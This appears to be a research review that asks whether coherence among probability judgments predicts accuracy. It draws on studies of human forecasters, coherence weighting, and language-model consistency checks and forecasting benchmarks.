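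On one question, a hypothetical model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and splits the rest among three wrong answers, none above 25 per cent. On a second question, it gives the right answer 45 per cent of the time and a single wrong answer 55 per cent. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises from 40 to 100 per cent on the first question and falls from 45 per cent to zero on the second. Average accuracy rises from 42.5 to 50 per cent, and the model becomes perfectly consistent on both questions.

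Such training can improve accuracy a lot when a model's errors are scattered. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B's most probable continuation gave the right answer to 16 per cent of the school mathematics problems, while a vote among its sampled solutions was right on 44 per cent. A reward based on the vote would push the model towards the higher figure, but it would also reward a wrong answer on the other 56 per cent of problems. Training might still correct some of those errors if methods that the model strengthens on easier problems carry over to harder ones. It is less likely to correct a popular misconception, because most of the model's answers to related questions are likely to reflect the same misconception.

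The training also removes a useful sign of uncertainty. Before it, the model's answers to the second question split 55 to 45, so a careful user could see that the model is unsure and look the answer up. Afterwards the model gives the wrong answer every time, even if the user asks again or rewords the question.

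## Whether more coherent people and models are more accurate

Besides training models to be more consistent, researchers can check whether people and models that are already more coherent are right more often. If coherence is a sign of truth, they should be, and adjusting incoherent probabilities to make them coherent should also make them more accurate.

A link between coherence and accuracy could have three explanations:

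- *Noise.* Every estimate contains some random error. Related questions supply extra estimates of the same thing, and combining them cancels part of the error.
- *Ability.* Careful, knowledgeable judges make fewer mistakes and also contradict themselves less. Coherence would then help to identify good judges, but making a poor judge coherent would not help.
- *Information.* The fit between someone's answers to related questions is evidence that those particular answers are right, even after allowing for noise and general ability.

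The argument for using logic to separate truth from assertion depends on the last explanation being correct. Removing noise only brings answers closer to the judge's average answer, which may be a mistake that many people share.

### Repairing people's probabilities

Suppose someone gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5. The total is 0.2 too high, and subtracting 0.1 from each number gives the nearest coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4. The Brier score, or average squared error, falls from 0.17 to 0.16 if the statement is true and from 0.37 to 0.36 if it is false. The accuracy theorem guarantees such a gain for any incoherent set of probabilities. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) instead uses a measure of distance from information theory, both to elicit language models' beliefs and to merge expert forecasts.

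Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, combined this kind of repair with giving more weight to people whose answers had needed less of it. They asked 58 psychology students to give probabilities for four statements on each of 60 topics. On the moon landing, for example, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man to walk on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. The repaired and weighted answers were up to 30 per cent more accurate than a plain average.

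Suppose a judge whose answers are at distance *d* from the nearest coherent pair gets a weight of e^(−10*d*). The person who said 0.7 and 0.5 is at a distance of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14, and so gets a weight of 0.24, while a perfectly coherent judge gets 1. If the coherent judge gives the statement 0.9, the weighted average of 0.9 and the repaired 0.6 is 0.84, whereas the plain average is 0.75.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed the students' answers in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023) to find out how much the weighting contributes. They repaired everyone's probabilities first, so any further gain had to come from the weights. They also measured accuracy by the average absolute error, which plain averaging can't reduce on questions of fact. If two people give a true statement 0.6 and 0.8, their errors are 0.4 and 0.2, and the error of their average is 0.3, which is the average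 of their errors. Weighting by coherence still cut the error by up to 21.4 per cent. Averaging out noise can't explain that, so the more coherent students' answers must have been closer to the truth.

### When coherence reveals knowledge

The weights worked better for the 30 students who saw related statements separated by all the other topics than for the 28 who saw them together. Collins and colleagues' explanation is that a student who knows that Armstrong was first will answer consistently without remembering any earlier answer, while a student who is guessing will probably forget the earlier guess and contradict it. When the statements appear together, however, anyone who understands the rule can make the numbers consistent.

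This supports the information explanation, but it weakens the case for consistency constraints. Coherence was a useful sign of knowledge when nobody enforced it. A constraint puts a model in the position of the students who saw the statements together, because it rewards the model for making its answers consistent whether or not it knows which are right.

The reanalysis also tested whether coherence mainly identifies able people. If it did, weighting students by their coherence on the other 59 topics should have worked nearly as well as weighting them by their coherence on the topic itself. Collins and colleagues found that it brought small gains when the statements were far apart and almost none when they were together. A student's coherence on a topic is therefore some evidence of their knowledge of that topic, but little evidence of their knowledge of others.

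Ability may matter more among forecasters. Collins and colleagues cite research in which "superforecasters", the most accurate 2 per cent in a large geopolitical tournament, did better than others on tests of logical coherence. Some earlier studies found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy, which Collins and colleagues attribute to small samples and a coherence measure in which opposite errors cancelled out.

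Coherence can also be part of what makes an answer correct. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a made-up case about a detainee who belonged to one of four tribes. They received each tribe's size and statistics on 12 clues, and estimated the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to sum to one and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61 per cent. But the right answers followed from the numbers in the case by the rules of probability, so anyone who applied the rules correctly would be both coherent and accurate. The task therefore doesn't test whether logic can correct a false belief about the world.

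### Coherent people who are wrong

Someone who knows nothing about a subject can still be coherent by answering 0.5 to every question. Collins and colleagues also analysed 2,858 participants who had to work out probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics. Giving more weight to more coherent participants cut the error by up to 38 per cent. But four participants had answered 0.5 to everything, which was perfectly coherent and off by about 0.25 on average. Under the strongest weighting, groups of 100 were slightly less accurate than groups of 25 in one version of the task, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four.

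A different rule can expose the habit of answering 0.5 to mean "I don't know". Someone who gives 0.5 to both "Armstrong was first" and "Armstrong was not first" passes the negation test, because the two answers add up to 1. But the probability that Armstrong was first and the probability that Aldrin was first should add up to the probability that one of them was first. Answering 0.5 to all three breaks this rule, because the first two add up to 1. Karvetski and colleagues got better results from this rule than from others they tried, and Collins and colleagues attribute the advantage to people who use 0.5 in this way.

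No rule can identify someone who is certain and consistently wrong, such as a student who is sure that Aldrin was first on the moon. Collins and colleagues found that strong weighting usually favored confident, coherent people who were right, but greatly reduced accuracy when those people were wrong. Confident, coherent people who are wrong would be common if many people shared a misconception.

### Measuring incoherence by guaranteed profit

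Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether more coherent language models make better forecasts. They treat a model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning. A trader who moves the price of an event from *p* to *r* gains log(*r*/*p*) if the event happens and log[(1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)] if it doesn't. The incoherence of a set of forecasts is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee whatever happens. For a statement with probability *p* and a negation with probability *q*, this is

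−2 log[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)].

With prices of 0.7 and 0.5, the trader earns a guaranteed profit of 0.043 by moving them to 0.604 and 0.396, almost the same as the nearest pair found earlier. The same error in the sum gives a larger guaranteed profit when a price is near 0 or 1. Prices of 0.5 and 0.6 miss a sum of one by 0.1, as do prices of 0.89 and 0.01, but the guaranteed profit is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

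Paleka and colleagues checked forecasts from 2024 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several Llama models, against ten logical rules. They scored the forecasts on 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's incoherence and its Brier score. Higher Brier scores mean less accurate forecasts, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last row replaces incoherence with the error rate on the MMLU knowledge test.

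| Measure | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Entailment | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Most research into truth variables relies on negation, paraphrase and entailment, but coherence on these relations predicted accuracy little or not at all on the news questions. Forecasters who were more coherent by the negation rule were even somewhat less accurate. Coherence by the conditional rule was far more informative. This rule requires, for example, that a candidate's chance of winning the nomination, multiplied by the chance of winning the election if nominated, equal the chance of winning both. A forecaster can't satisfy it by copying a number or subtracting it from one, and so needs some grasp of how the events are connected.

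Errors on MMLU predicted forecasting accuracy almost as well as the ten rules combined, which suggests that ability explains much of the correlation. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of it to better models being both more consistent and better at forecasting. Their second measure of incoherence, based on a statistical test, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66, so coherence may help predict accuracy beyond what ability predicts. But the comparison covers fewer than 15 forecasters, too few to compare models of equal ability.

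### What happened when researchers enforced consistency

If ability produces the correlation, forcing a model to be coherent shouldn't improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, without retraining it. For each question, they generated a logically related one, calculated the trader's best prices for both, and used the new price as the forecast. They did this for up to four rounds. The table shows the results on news questions after the fourth round.

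| Rule enforced | Violation of that rule | Violation of all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Averaging over a second event | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Under the last rule, an event's probability must equal the average of its probability if a second event happens and its probability if it doesn't, weighted by how likely each case is.

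Enforcing the negation rule removed most violations of it but made the forecasts about 9 per cent less accurate. It also raised violations of the conditional rule from 0.062 to 0.131. Enforcing negation and paraphrase together gave a Brier score of 0.202. Enforcing either of the other two rules alone improved accuracy by 5 to 6 per cent, but Paleka and colleagues do not regard these gains as reliable.

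The loss of accuracy doesn't contradict the theorem, because Paleka and colleagues scored only the original questions, not their negations. The model is probably worse at judging negated questions, and the repair added those errors to its forecasts.

The gain from paraphrases fits the noise explanation, because the repair averages the log-odds of answers to different wordings of one question. To show that logic contributed anything more, researchers would have to compare this repair with averaging the same number of repeated answers to the original wording.

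### Incoherence that is not noise

Asking a model the same question twice can show how much of its incoherence is random. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li and colleagues asked Jev, the model that outputs probabilities instead of text, every question twice. Random variation between the two answers would by itself put the summed probabilities of a statement and its negation an average of 0.013 away from one. The actual gap was 0.064, and averaging the two answers reduced it only to 0.063. Most of Jev's incoherence therefore comes from a stable bias that asking again would not remove.

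A logical check can detect part of that bias without the right answers, because Jev's probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to more than one. This reveals an error but doesn't show which label is right. Li and colleagues point out that a system could give every label a probability of one third and every negation two thirds, and satisfy all their rules, even though these probabilities contain no information about the text.

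Li and colleagues' comparison with the language model Qwen3.8-27B shows that coherence and accuracy can be only loosely related. Qwen's probabilities for a statement and its negation missed a sum of one by 0.293, more than four times Jev's error. Yet its most probable label matched the reference label for 56.3 per cent of texts, not far below Jev's 63.8 per cent. Qwen's error fell to 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities and the researchers didn't read them from the first word of its reply. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, so much of its incoherence came from how the researchers obtained the numbers.

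More capable models aren't always more coherent either. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested the next-word predictions of pretrained models on negation, mutual exclusivity and consistency. Larger models satisfied some of the constraints less often than smaller ones.

### Stable answers and right answers

Comparing different answers from the same model removes differences in general ability. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, made this comparison by adding irrelevant sentences to questions, such as a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 to altered versions, then measured how much the distribution of answers changed. A smaller change gives a higher consistency score.

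The table shows how well this score separates right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. The figures are averages over 16 models. The last column uses a simpler score, the agreement among repeated answers to the unaltered question.

| Benchmark | With irrelevant sentences | Repeating the question |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 |
| FActScore (facts in long answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 |
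| HumanEval (computer code) | 0.847 | 0.812 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 |

Stable answers are clearly more likely to be right on most of these benchmarks, and stability when the context changes predicts accuracy slightly better than stability when the question is repeated. A model's general ability can't explain the link between stability and accuracy, but the difficulty of the questions can, because easy questions produce answers that are both stable and right.

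The weak result on statistics is informative because models gave stable but wrong answers to many of those questions. Wu and colleagues call such questions "biased" and suggest that they trigger misconceptions shared by many models. Their evidence for misconceptions is indirect, since they label every question with below-median accuracy and above-median consistency "biased". Further support comes from a 2023 study by Raj and others, cited by Paleka and colleagues, which found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, the benchmark built from popular misconceptions. Stable answers seem to indicate that a model has learned something well rather than that it is guessing, but what it has learned may be a popular mistake.

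### Why forecasts are a better test

Many benchmarks measure agreement with people. More than half of Li and colleagues' test consists of sentence pairs each labelled by 100 people. For one pair, 60 chose "contradiction", 37 "neutral" and 3 "entailment". If the most popular label were the reference answer, an assertion variable that predicted it would be perfectly accurate. Coherence could therefore correlate with accuracy on such questions without bringing a model closer to the truth.

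Forecasts can be graded against what later happens. If an event happens after training ends, its outcome can't be in the training text, and people's agreement about who will win an election doesn't change the result. Grading still needs care because the recorded outcomes can be wrong. Paleka and colleagues used an AI system with internet access to check the outcomes of their news questions, and they estimate that fewer than 5 per cent of the resulting labels were wrong.

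Accurate forecasts don't show that a model has learned more than people's opinions, because the average opinion of a crowd is often a good forecast. A better test uses questions on which a coherent forecast and the crowd disagree. Suppose the crowd gives each of 100 events a probability of 0.8, while making a model's probabilities coherent produces 0.6. If 80 of the events happen, the crowd has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.20. If only 60 happen, the coherent forecasts have the better score, 0.24 against 0.28. Researchers must choose the questions before they know the outcomes, because if they kept only the events on which the crowd turned out to be wrong, almost any forecaster who disagreed with it would look good.

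Research on human forecasts comes close to this test. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) used nearly half a million probabilities from about 16,000 people on events related to the 2008 American presidential election. It combined these forecasts and adjusted them to be coherent. Giving more weight to people who seemed more credible, partly because they were more coherent, made the result significantly more accurate than weighting everyone equally. But the weights were assigned to people rather than to individual answers, so the gain could come from the forecasters' ability rather than from coherence itself.

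To isolate information, researchers could space related questions far apart, as in the student experiment, and weight each answer by its coherence with that person's or model's answers to the related questions. They could then compare these weights with weights based on unrelated questions, which would capture general ability, and on repeated answers, which would capture noise. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028 that would suit such a test for models. Researchers can measure coherence and record the crowd's forecasts now, but must wait for the events to measure accuracy.
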